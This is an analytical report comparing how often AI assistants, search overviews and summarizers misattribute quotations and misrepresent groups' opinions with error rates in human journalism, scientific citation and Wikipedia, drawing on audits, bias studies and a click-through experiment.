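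All of these results are old for products that change so quickly. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the test, and OpenAI had replaced that model with GPT-5 before the results came out in October 2025. In a press release that month, the EBU (2025) said its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No 2026 round seems to have appeared, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures in July. The types of error are probably a better guide to current assistants than the percentages.

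### Naming the article behind an excerpt

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of an excerpt. They chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, copied an excerpt from each, and asked eight tools for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original within its first three results.

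The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that AI search tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly, with rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. These rates don't show how often a tool credited the wrong publisher, because the researchers also marked an answer as partly incorrect if it named the right article but had the wrong link. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

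The clearest figure on misattribution comes from DeepSeek, which named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 news excerpts.

The tools seldom said that they couldn't find an article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot, by contrast, declined more often than it answered. The paid version of Perplexity and the newer Grok 3 gave more correct answers than their free counterparts but also more incorrect ones, mainly because they guessed more often.

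A licensing deal between an AI company and a publisher did not guarantee correct credit. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner, Hearst, had a content partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the ten Chronicle excerpts. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies for three of ten Texas Tribune articles, even though the Tribune was a Perplexity partner. Those copies did contain the excerpts, so the links were not false in the way DeepSeek's answers were, but they took readers and credit away from the Tribune, which had done the reporting.

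Few people paste an excerpt into a chatbot to find out who published it. The researchers also ran each query only once, although the answers can change between attempts. Some publishers blocked some of the tools, which could explain why a tool didn't recognize an article but doesn't justify naming a different one. The test measured how well the tools could identify a publisher, not how faithfully they would have summarized the article.

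### False headlines inside a publisher's alert

Unlike an assistant's answers, which appear in the assistant's own app, Apple's notification summaries replaced the text of alerts from news apps and so looked as if the publishers had written them.

The false alert about Luigi Mangione appeared the week Apple launched the feature in the UK. It was one of three summaries in a single notification. BBC News found the other two, about Syria and South Korea, accurate, which probably made the false one more believable. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) describes two more false alerts with the BBC's logo. One said Luke Littler had won the world darts final, which had not yet been played, and the other said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

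The BBC complained in December 2024. According to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to label the summaries more clearly as AI-written. Critics said this was not enough because a label would not correct false headlines. After another error, in a summary of Washington Post stories, Apple switched the feature off for all news and entertainment apps. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, said the feature should not return until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, a standard that no summarizer or human headline writer could meet.

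Apple brought the summaries back later in 2025 with iOS 26. 9to5Mac reported from a test version that people who turned them on for news would see a red warning to verify the information. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reported that the summaries had also gained the label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Its writer used to notice about one inaccurate summary a week and could not recall any since the change. That is one person's impression, but there is little other evidence. MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025) noted that Apple had not disclosed how many error reports it had received from users.

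A 2026 test suggests that Apple's model still resolved ambiguities it should have left open. For AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases*, researchers had the model summarize 70,000 texts in which a pronoun could refer to people in different professions, and it picked one in 77% of the summaries. In a separate set of 900 ambiguous social situations, it invented an association 15% of the time, compared with 6% for a Google model a third of its size. The researchers wrote these texts to be ambiguous, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the model makes such errors in ordinary messages, but a wrong guess about who "she" is in a real message would be a misassignment.

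### From an AI summary to a journalist's own article

Readers of an assistant's answer know that a machine wrote it. When a journalist copies a false quotation from the answer into an article, readers lose that warning because the quotation now has the journalist's authority as well as the supposed speaker's.

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor in chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and former head of the publisher Mediahuis's Irish division, later became Mediahuis's "Journalism and Society fellow". He said the role included exploring the responsible use of AI in newsrooms. In early 2026 Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, examined Vandermeersch's Substack newsletter. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) reports that 15 of the newsletter's 53 posts contained quotations that AI or someone else had fabricated. One post, about a CJR issue on the future of journalism, contained false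 quotations attributed to eight people. Vandermeersch apologized and was suspended from his fellowship.

He said he had used AI tools to summarize reports and then worked from the summaries, "trusting they were accurate". He also said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. The CJR article's writer, one of the eight, rejected this second point because there was no original statement to paraphrase. Removing the quotation marks would have fixed an altered quotation like Sharon Graham's, but an invented one would still have credited the speaker with a view they had never expressed.

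The writer spent some time searching for the supposed remark, which included the phrase "immersive knowledge". Google's AI Overviews suggested a speech by someone else, which quoted the writer on a different subject. Anyone who checked only that the speech was real and contained the writer's name could have taken it as confirmation. Vandermeersch could have checked his quotations more easily, by searching for each one in the report he had asked the AI to summarize.

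## Do summaries misstate what communities say and think?

A reader can check a quotation against the speech or article it supposedly came from. To check a claim such as "Residents want the bridge repaired", someone has to read all the comments and count, because no single resident speaks for the others. Many false attributions to groups therefore misstate how many members hold a view, although a summary can also attribute an opinion to a group when none of its members expressed it.

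### One hundred comments about a bridge

Suppose Ferrow's council asks residents what to do about the cracked bridge and receives 100 comments. Of the people who commented, 55 want it repaired, 30 want a new bridge, and 15 want the old one permanently closed to cars. Here are three ways a summary could misstate their views.

| Summary | Split it implies | Residents who would have to change their minds to make it true |
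|---|---|---|
| "Residents want the bridge repaired." | 100, 0, 0 | 45 |
| "Residents are evenly split between repairs and a new bridge." | 50, 50, 0 | 20 |
| "Residents want the bridge closed to cars." | 0, 0, 100 | 85 |

The last column is half the sum of the differences between the real numbers (*p*) and the implied ones (*q*):

distance = ½ × (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + |*p*₃ − *q*₃|)

For the second summary, that is ½ × (5 + 20 + 15) = 20.

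The first summary attributes the majority's view to everyone, which hides the disagreement. This escalates the claim, much as dropping a medical study's limits on who took part would. The second departs least from the source but could mislead the council badly, since it turns a 25-point lead into a tie. The third reports a minority's view as the town's, which might happen if those 15 people wrote the longest and angriest comments.

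The summary "Most residents want the bridge repaired" leaves out 45 people but doesn't attribute anything false to them. A test that compares proportions may still fail it for covering only one side, so such tests measure omission and false attribution together.

They can also miss errors that don't involve the split. If a Courier columnist writes that the town has lost faith in the council, and a summary reads "Residents say they have lost faith in the council", a claim about the group has become a claim by it. That is a misassignment. "Residents would accept a toll to pay for repairs" is an insertion if no comment mentioned a toll. Insertions of this kind are hard for the group itself to notice, because each resident knows only their own comment and may assume that others asked for a toll. (A large group also usually can't sue for defamation.)

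### Tests of proportion

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, gave five models sets of 30 political tweets or 8 product reviews, split either evenly or three to one between two sides. When simply asked for a summary, the models produced unfair ones 54.7% to 58.2% of the time, depending on the model. Adding "be fair with your output" to the request made little difference.

This yes-or-no measure comes from *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023). It is strict for short summaries because one with three statements can't divide them evenly between two sides. A companion measure of how far the summaries under-represented opinions averaged only about 8%.

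Proportion is only one reasonable standard. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) measured whether a summary covers each side's documents equally well, and found that the two standards gave very different results. A summary of the Ferrow comments with one sentence for each camp would give 15 people as much space as 55. That would suit a councillor who wants to know every objection, but not one who wants to know which option is most popular.

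Summaries of large collections of opinions represent minority views slightly but consistently less well than other views. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 how AI had changed their lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Several models summarized the answers, and a small model trained on human ratings scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Opinions that participants considered to be in the minority scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Randomly chosen groups differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gap.

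People who think they hold a minority opinion are not always right. One of them wrote only that more data was needed on tariffs, which resembled many mainstream answers. The researchers therefore also used software to pick out unusual opinions, such as the view that tariffs help restart conversations about race. These opinions scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average, but fewer than a tenth of all opinions were classed as minority views by both the software and the people who held them. Leaving an argument as rare as the one about race out of a summary of 1,000 answers is not obviously a mistake. The scoring model's results also correlated only moderately with people's judgments, at about 0.48.

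A summary that blends opposing views can report an opinion that nobody held. If half of a film's critics find the pacing thrilling and half find it tedious, a summary that calls it "adequate" misreports all of them. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) found directly opposed views on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing, for about 40% of the films in a large collection of reviews. GPT-5 and one of the Qwen models could preserve such disagreements reasonably well, but other models using the same method did much worse.

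### Left out or misreported

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* tries to separate omission from misrepresentation. The researchers had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches in total. Another model then reconstructed each speaker's contribution from each summary, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original speech. They counted content missing from the reconstruction as omission and content with no basis in the speech as misrepresentation.

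The two Claude models represented left-of-centre parties more fully than other parties, mainly because they omitted less of what those parties' members had said. Speaking order affected representation more than language did, and most models underrepresented speakers in the middle of a debate. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention didn't fix this.

However, when measuring misrepresentation, the researchers gave a summary a perfect accuracy score for any speaker it left out, because it had attributed nothing false to them. A party could therefore appear to be accurately reported even if a model often left out its members.

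### Canada's consultation on AI

Governments already use AI to analyze public consultations. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (July 2026) described a British pilot to help planning officers group and summarize residents' comments. Canada went further in a public consultation on its national AI strategy, which drew over 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. Language models sorted the responses, people reviewed the results, and officials used them to draft a report on what the government had heard.

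*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared two of the report's six-sentence summaries, on education and on trust, with 5,253 of the original responses. Software scored how close each response was in meaning to the nearest summary sentence. The average was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. When Mahajan used six randomly chosen responses as the summary instead, the averages were 0.565 and 0.579.

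Mahajan concludes that the official summaries represented the public worse than a random selection of responses did. But the comparison probably favors the random responses, because they share the other responses' informal style as well as their content. The official scores were also only about two standard deviations below the random average, so some random selections would have done just as badly.

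Mahajan also describes 16.9% of the education respondents and 15.3% of the trust respondents as effectively excluded. The cutoff was one standard deviation below the average score. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people fall below that line however good the summary is. Whose responses fell below the cutoff is more informative than how many did. Software grouped the responses by content, and a language model named the groups.

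| Group of responses | Topic | Responses | Below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Skepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Workforce skills | Education | 335 | 0.0% |
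| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 503 | 0.0% |

Critics of AI scored worst overall, which is a serious problem for a consultation on AI. But the pattern is less consistent than Mahajan suggests. The summary covered skeptics of AI in education almost completely, while half of the people who asked for transparency and regulation fell below the cutoff. A low score can also come from fair generalization, as in Mahajan's own example of a summary that turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement".

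The government also used AI to summarize 32 papers and reports from its expert committee. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, found "far less consensus" about regulation in the experts' reports than in the public's responses. Some experts feared that government grants were shielding firms from competition, an issue the official summary didn't address. But Geist also used AI to summarize the reports, so this comparison could contain the same kinds of error.

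It is hard to tell whether software or officials caused the gaps in Canada's report. BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* criticized the government for not making clear what instructions the models received or how people checked the results.

A Scottish test had a better outcome on a narrower task. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* describes a tool that sorted responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes. It scored 0.76 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with human reviewers, and its errors had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked. Sorting comments this way preserves the numbers, but an official can still misstate them when writing the report. The sorting may also work less well for some groups. Computer Weekly quotes a warning from a report on another British government tool that models may do worse on responses in "poor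 English" or slang.

### The same record for a man and a woman

A summary of a consultation may give a group less space because its members wrote less or made unusual arguments. To rule out such explanations, researchers can change only the identity of the person in a text. Rickman (2025), at the London School of Economics, did this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London. Each description had a male and a female version that were otherwise identical. Four models summarized both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

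Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in themes or wording. Google's Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms for men than for women. It also described men's needs more directly, using "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. Some pairs of summaries differed considerably.

| Gemma on the man | Gemma on the woman with the same record |
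|---|---|
| Treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | Had "subsequent health complications" |
| "unable to receive chemotherapy" | "Chemotherapy is not recommended" |
| "currently underweight" | Had "ongoing issues with inadequate food intake" |

The first pair is mostly an omission, since "health complications" is vague but true. The chemotherapy pair is closer to false attribution, because being unable to have a treatment is different from being advised against it. At least one of those summaries probably misstated the record.

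Councils allocate care according to need, so a reader of these summaries might give the man priority. Rickman did not test whether care workers would do so. The models were small and from 2024, and Gemma and Llama 3 gave different results, so their results may not hold for the products councils use now.

In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on race using 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans told their life stories. Three small open models summarized each interview and listed the person's core values, sometimes with the person's race and gender in the prompt. When the prompt identified the speaker as a Black man, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth for the same interview.

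### Opinions that nobody expressed

Large tests have found under-representation, but the evidence that summaries invent positions for groups is mostly a handful of examples. In one, from the life stories, a Black interviewee described growing up with little positive contact with white people, and a model's summary turned this into "hatred for white people". The summary inserted the hatred, and a reader who already believed the stereotype might not question it. Psychology researchers who checked summaries of eight interviews found racial stereotypes only in those about Black people, but just four of the interviewees were Black.

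Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 diagnoses that were not in the original records, or about one in every 1,600 summaries. The gender differences therefore came mainly from what Gemma left out. But a search for medical terms could not have caught an invented attitude or wish. *AdvSumm* (2025) measured invented content after swapping nationalities in the source text, but it tested BART, a model from 2019.

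Mahajan had a language model judge whether Canadian respondents had said what each sentence in the official report attributed to them. The model classed three of the six education sentences as inferred, meaning plausible but not directly stated. No response closely matched one of these, "Public infrastructure must ensure equitable access to these opportunities". If the public didn't ask for this, the report presented an official's or a model's idea as something the government had heard.

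These labels are not very reliable. The judge classed a sentence about strong skepticism and strict regulation as inferred, but accepted another sentence as directly stated even though it was further from the responses. Mahajan counts one education sentence as a reversal because it reported that people "emphasized" critical thinking over narrow technical training, when the closest responses wanted critical thinking to replace AI training altogether. The sentence seems to soften those responses more than reverse them.

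Models might also fill gaps with stereotypes. *The Empty Chair* (2025) cites earlier research in which models asked to speak for minority groups risked caricaturing them. A summarizer has at least some of the group's own words to work from, but if only two farmers comment on the Ferrow bridge, it has very little evidence for a sentence about what "local farmers" want.

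## How accurate are human reporters and aggregators at the same task?

Reporters, scientists and encyclopedia editors also summarize what other people have said, and researchers have counted their mistakes since the 1930s. Those counts give some idea of a normal human error rate, although most don't measure the same thing as the audits of AI systems do.

### Asking the people in the story

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota clipped 1,000 items from three Minneapolis newspapers and mailed them to people named in them, asking what was wrong. According to figures Stray reprinted in a blog post on news accuracy, Charnley's results covered 591 stories, which averaged 0.77 errors each, and 46% of them had at least one error.

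Researchers have repeated this kind of survey ever since. Scott Maier of the University of Oregon published the largest in 2005, and the American Journalism Review dates its fieldwork to 2002 and 2003. He sent 4,800 local stories from 14 American newspapers to people named in them and got 3,287 back. The respondents found at least one error in 61% of the returned stories.

That 61% combines two kinds of complaint. Factual errors, such as a wrong name, date or quotation, appeared in 48% of the stories. Almost as many contained what these researchers call subjective errors, meaning material that is technically correct but misleading. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports much the same survey, run on ten European regional papers in 2008.

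| Country | Stories returned | Factual error | Subjective error | Misquotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,287 of 4,800 | 48.2% | 46.5% | 21.0% |
| Switzerland | 504 of 1,000 | 60% | 55.5% | 26.5% |
| Italy | 154 of 1,000 | 51.9% | 55.8% | Above the US rate |

The errors in the last column are the closest to false attribution. More than a fifth of the American stories and more than a quarter of the Swiss ones contained words that the person quoted denied saying in that form. A separate complaint, that a quotation was distorted or out of context, was about as common. Most people considered misquotations fairly minor, rating them on average 3.0 in the United States and 2.5 in Switzerland on a scale from 1 (minor error) to 7 (major error).

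People who felt wronged may have been more eager to reply. Maier's 61% would fall to 42% if every American story that got no reply was free of errors, and rise to 73% if every one had an error. The Italian figures are based on so few replies that Porlezza and colleagues call them exploratory.

A person's own account of what they said is also weak evidence. For *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast (1982) asked reporters at two San Jose newspapers about the errors that sources had found in 47% of 270 stories. Excluding headlines, which reporters don't usually write, the sources made 200 specific complaints, and the reporters disputed 78% of them. Reporters accepted 46% of the complaints about plain facts but only 5% of those about omissions, misquotations and emphasis. Younger reporters accepted 14% of complaints, and those over 35 accepted 40%, which suggests that some of the denials were stubbornness.

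In Tillinghast's data, reporters admitted about 44 errors in 270 stories, so at most 16% of the stories had an admitted error, and fewer if some had several. These numbers don't support his conclusion that, even by the reporters' own account, two stories in ten contain mistakes.

The truth presumably lies between the two sides. An Irish study that Porlezza and colleagues describe avoided the problem by having researchers check 54 newspaper items themselves, and they found errors in 29 (54%). The sample is small, but it suggests that the people named in stories are not simply making up complaints. They can also be too lenient. William Blankenburg, who surveyed two West Coast newspapers in the late 1960s, found that people were less critical of reporters they knew.

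### Quotations checked against recordings

Adrienne Lehrer, a linguist at the University of Arizona, compared national publications' reports of the 1984 presidential debates with recordings. The Deseret News reported that 40% of the quotations were not word for word.

Her examples, some from other stories, range from harmless to serious. One speaker said "greenery" and the newspaper printed "landscaping", which changes little. A candidate who asked "Isn't the real question, will we be better off?" appeared in print as stating that this was the real question, which makes him sound surer of himself. Another speaker said "Spanish" and the writer put "Mexican", which is a different claim.

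These resemble the altered quotations that broadcasters found in AI assistants' answers. By the EBU's counts, about 40% of the assistants' answers that contained a quotation had a problem with it, large or small. The match with Lehrer's figure is partly coincidence, because she counted quotations and the EBU counted answers, which can contain several. But her figure does show that quotation marks in a newspaper didn't guarantee a speaker's exact words even before AI assistants.

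Journalists often deliberately quote people differently from the recording. Haapanen (2017), in *Quoting Practices in Written Journalism*, compared interview recordings with the published articles, then had the journalists reconstruct why they had quoted as they did. One common change is to leave out the question. Suppose a Courier reporter asks Ruth Adeyemi, "Could road salt have contributed?" and she answers, "It's possible, yes." If the Courier prints "It's possible that road salt contributed," the quotation keeps her meaning and her doubt but makes it look as if she raised the subject herself, though the reporter can at least explain that choice if asked.

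### Exaggeration passed from one writer to the next

News stories about research are closer to machine summaries, because the writer starts from a document that anyone can compare with the story. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues checked 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with 668 news stories, for claims that went further than the underlying scientific papers.

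Causal claims were rated for strength on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the bottom, "might increase" is higher, and "increases cancer risk" is at the top. A story counted as exaggerated if its main claim rated higher than the paper's strongest claim.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
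|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal or cell research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The last column is a rough estimate of how often journalists exaggerated when the press release had not. Those rates are well below the overall news rates of 36%, 39% and 47%. By a rough calculation from the study's numbers, 70% to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated press release. Writers who work from the paper itself can mostly avoid the problem, as the experts at NEJM Journal Watch did.

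Journalists may not always have copied the exaggeration, since an exciting finding could tempt a press officer and a reporter separately. Exaggeration did little to attract news coverage. Among releases about correlations, 57% of the exaggerated ones were covered, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that universities' causal claims later became more restrained.

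A reporter who repeats an inflated press release represents the university's claim accurately but misreports the paper. "The university says wine causes cancer" would be true, while "the study found that wine causes cancer" would overstate the finding. Similarly, an AI overview of the news story can match the page it cites exactly and still attribute a claim to the scientists that they never wrote.

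There is less evidence about news aggregation, in which one outlet retells another's report. Porlezza and colleagues describe two German studies. Breiden (2002) found that news agencies generally handled press releases accurately, and that most factual errors were already in the releases. Baerns (1999) found that about 90% of agency news was correct, but that newspapers multiplied the errors in the rest instead of correcting them.

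Human summaries of the accuracy research contain the same kinds of errors. The European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) stated that 61% of Maier's stories contained factual inaccuracies. The factual rate was 48%, so the article overstated the problem. It also concluded that American journalists had become less accurate since Charnley's 46%, although Maier's factual rate is close to Charnley's and researchers began to count subjective errors separately only in 1967. The accepted manuscript by Porlezza and colleagues introduces a 1967 study by Fred Berry but credits its result to "Brown", whose separate survey it describes just before. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but both come from specialists in journalistic accuracy.

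### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations in scientific papers are the best human comparison for AI citations, because researchers have audited both by opening the cited source and checking whether it supports the claim. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 audits of medical papers, covering about 32,000 citations, and estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

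About half of the errors were major. In one case a paper made a firm claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error might turn "42 abscesses in 40 patients" into "42 patients". Many of the studies also counted it as an error to cite a review for a finding it took from someone else's paper, which credits the wrong researchers.

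The error rate has not improved since the 1980s. The citations date from 1984 to 2022, so chatbots can have written almost none of them. Results vary widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* checked 250 citations in leading journals and found a rate of 25%.

Some of this variation comes from how errors are counted. If a paper cites a reference three times and misuses it once, the error rate is 100% per reference but 33% per use. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, argued for counting uses, which gives a lower rate. In 2015, Baethge and Jergas had reported a rate of 25.4% in a review of 28 studies. When they recounted the same studies by estimated uses, the rate fell to 17.0%.

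Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, asked cited authors, rather than outside checkers, to judge citations. Each of 2,648 researchers saw a real passage that cited their work, and 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. On another question, which measures false attribution better, 6.5% said their article was unrelated to the claim and 1.6% said it contradicted the claim. These add up to about 8%, the same as the rate of major errors that outside checkers found. Only about 2% of the people invited took part, so the match between the rates may be a coincidence, but it is some evidence that people don't always judge reports of their own work more harshly than outsiders do.

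Among authors who thought the citation oversimplified their article, 44% still considered it appropriate. An LLM judge told to flag every missing qualification would probably have failed some of those citations.

*OARelatedWork* (2024) is a dataset of the passages in which researchers summarize earlier studies. Its human-written summaries had a higher share of unverifiable statements than any other group in the comparison, at 23 of 121. Seven of the 23 lacked a citation, and software had garbled the text for six more. Only the remaining ten, about 8% of all the statements, had no basis in the source material.

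Wikipedia is the largest collection of human summaries that researchers have audited with the methods they use on machine-written ones. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) split 1,485 biographies into atomic claims and had GPT-4o mini compare them with the cited pages. The pages did not support 26.5% of the claims. In a pilot test on 160 claims, the human checkers agreed only moderately with one another, and the model agreed with them about as well.

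They also treated the opening section of each article as a summary of the rest. The rest of the article did not support 19.3% of the opening's claims, often because it never repeated the person's date or place of birth. Few of these claims are likely to be false. An editor may also have used a book or a paywalled article that the software couldn't open, or put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover several sentences. Audits of AI can miss support in similar ways, so a machine that scores 26.5% on such a test might be doing no worse than Wikipedia's volunteers.

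The medical authors' 16.9% is well below the 30.6% that Seo and colleagues found across ten search-connected models, though the best of those models did better than the authors. But the authors were experts who had months to write and had to satisfy reviewers, while the models answered questions from the public in a single attempt. The judging also differed, since people checked the medical citations and a language model checked the others.

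### From errors per story to errors per claim

Newspaper surveys count stories with errors, while most audits of overviews count unsupported claims, and this difference can change which source looks more accurate. In Maier's survey, 61% of newspaper stories contained an error, slightly more than the 58% of overviews for trending searches that contained at least one unsupported claim. But the newspapers had a lower error rate per claim.

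The formula for the chance that an overview contains an unsupported claim also works in reverse. If each story makes *n* claims and *s* is the share of stories with at least one error, the error rate per claim is:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

With *s* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, *p* is about 4.5%. Compared with 11.0% for Google's overviews, this suggests reporters are more than twice as accurate, but other reasonable inputs give very different results.

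| Change to the calculation | *s* | *n* | Error rate per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20 | 4.5% |
| Count factual errors only | 48% | 20 | 3.2% |
| Stories make fewer claims | 60% | 10 | 8.8% |
| Stories make more claims | 60% | 40 | 2.3% |
| Count only what Tillinghast's reporters admitted | 16% at most | 20 | 0.9% at most |

The figure of 20 claims per story is a guess, because these surveys did not count claims. The four-sentence report in the Ferrow Courier contains at least seven, so at that rate a story with 20 claims would have about a dozen sentences.

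The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. If they were independent, Maier's stories would have averaged about 0.9 errors each, but according to the figures Stray reprints, they averaged 1.36. Errors cluster in newspaper stories as they do in overviews, perhaps because a reporter who misunderstands the subject gets several things wrong at once. Dividing 1.36 by 20 gives 6.8% without assuming independence.

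The formula predicts too high an error rate for long stories when tested against Tillinghast's results on length. Sources found errors in 40% of stories under 10 inches long and 63% of those over 20 inches. Under the formula, doubling a story's length would raise 40% to 64% (1 − 0.6²), but most of the long stories must have been more than twice as long as most of the short ones, so the formula predicts an even higher figure for them.

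A harder problem is that the surveys and audits measure different things. In the surveys, people named in a story judge whether it is true and fair, while an audit checks whether a page supports a claim. If Colin Marsh lies to the Courier about the skipped inspections and the paper quotes him exactly, Adeyemi will mark an error, but the quotation would pass an audit. The surveys also count a misspelled name as an error, even if the story misrepresents no source. But they may miss errors about other people in the story, since Adeyemi can't tell whether the paper misquoted Marsh.

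Counting only misquotations, which affected 21% of the stories in Maier's survey, brings the comparison closer to attribution. Nobody counted the quotations from the person surveyed either, but if a typical story had two, the formula gives an error rate of 11% per quotation, and if it had five, about 5%.

The figure for overviews could also be as low as 5.3% because of the pages nobody could read. Given the newspaper evidence, then, reporters could be several times as accurate per claim as Google's overviews, or no more accurate. To find out which, researchers would have to give the same documents to reporters and models and have the same judges check both sets of summaries.

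### Editors, corrections and a fixed text

A newspaper story has a named author, which is one difference from AI overviews that error rates don't measure. Tillinghast could take each complaint to the reporter responsible and learn that the reporter had been careless, or thought the source was wrong. With an AI overview, there is no reporter to ask what a sentence was based on.

Other people also review most stories before publication. Porlezza and colleagues note that at least two full-time editors traditionally read an American story, while European reporters tend to review one another's work. They suggest this as one possible reason for the higher Swiss error rate. But editing can also add mistakes. More than half of Tillinghast's reporters named heavy cutting by editors as a likely cause of errors. Headlines, which the reporter usually doesn't write, were wrong in 15% of the American stories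 and 27% of the Swiss ones.

Under the American code of ethics for journalists, quoted in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, journalists should "admit mistakes and correct them promptly", but the ten newspapers in a follow-up study by Maier rarely did. Maier looked for corrections to 1,220 stories in which sources had found 2,615 factual errors. Slate reported that 23 of the stories, fewer than 2%, had led to a correction.

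Newspapers can't correct errors they don't know about, and only 130 of the sources had asked for a correction. But those requests produced only four corrections (3%), compared with just under 2% for the stories nobody had complained about. Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) gives some possible reasons: people may not have known whom to contact, editors may have been reluctant to admit mistakes in public, and the two sides may have disagreed about what was wrong. Similarly, only 11.3% of the researchers in Wakeling and colleagues' survey had ever done anything about an inappropriate citation of their work.

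Corrections are easier to get when a newspaper invites them. The New York Times printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, by which time it published a telephone number and email address for complaints. Slate's writer saw the increase as a sign of rigour, not worse reporting, which is plausible given how many errors other newspapers left uncorrected.

A printed story also stays the same for everyone. If the Courier misquotes Adeyemi, she, her employer and her neighbours all see the same sentence, and she can cut it out and show it to the editor. An overview's wording changes so often that she might never see the version her neighbour read. But an uncorrected error in a printed story stays in the archive, where the next reporter or search engine can repeat it under the Courier's name.

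## Do readers check the source, and whom do they blame?

A false attribution does most of its harm when readers believe it. Browsing records suggest that readers rarely open the cited page, where they could discover the error.

### Clicks from a page with an overview

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a field experiment with 1,065 American desktop users of the Chrome browser in January and February 2026. Each participant installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. For 396 of them, chosen at random, it left Google unchanged. For another 374 it removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of the people in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. (The extension sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but so many dropped out or bypassed it that Agarwal and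 Sen treat those results as exploratory.)

The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search in both groups.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search, where Google had an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
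| Clicks per search, overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Clicks per search, where Google had no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Overviews therefore cut clicks on unpaid links by 38% (0.23 ÷ 0.61) and made searches 33% more likely to end without such a click (18 ÷ 54). According to PPC Land, a June revision of the paper puts the two figures at 39.8% and 34.5%. The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Position may not be the cause, though, because Google may place overviews differently for different kinds of question.

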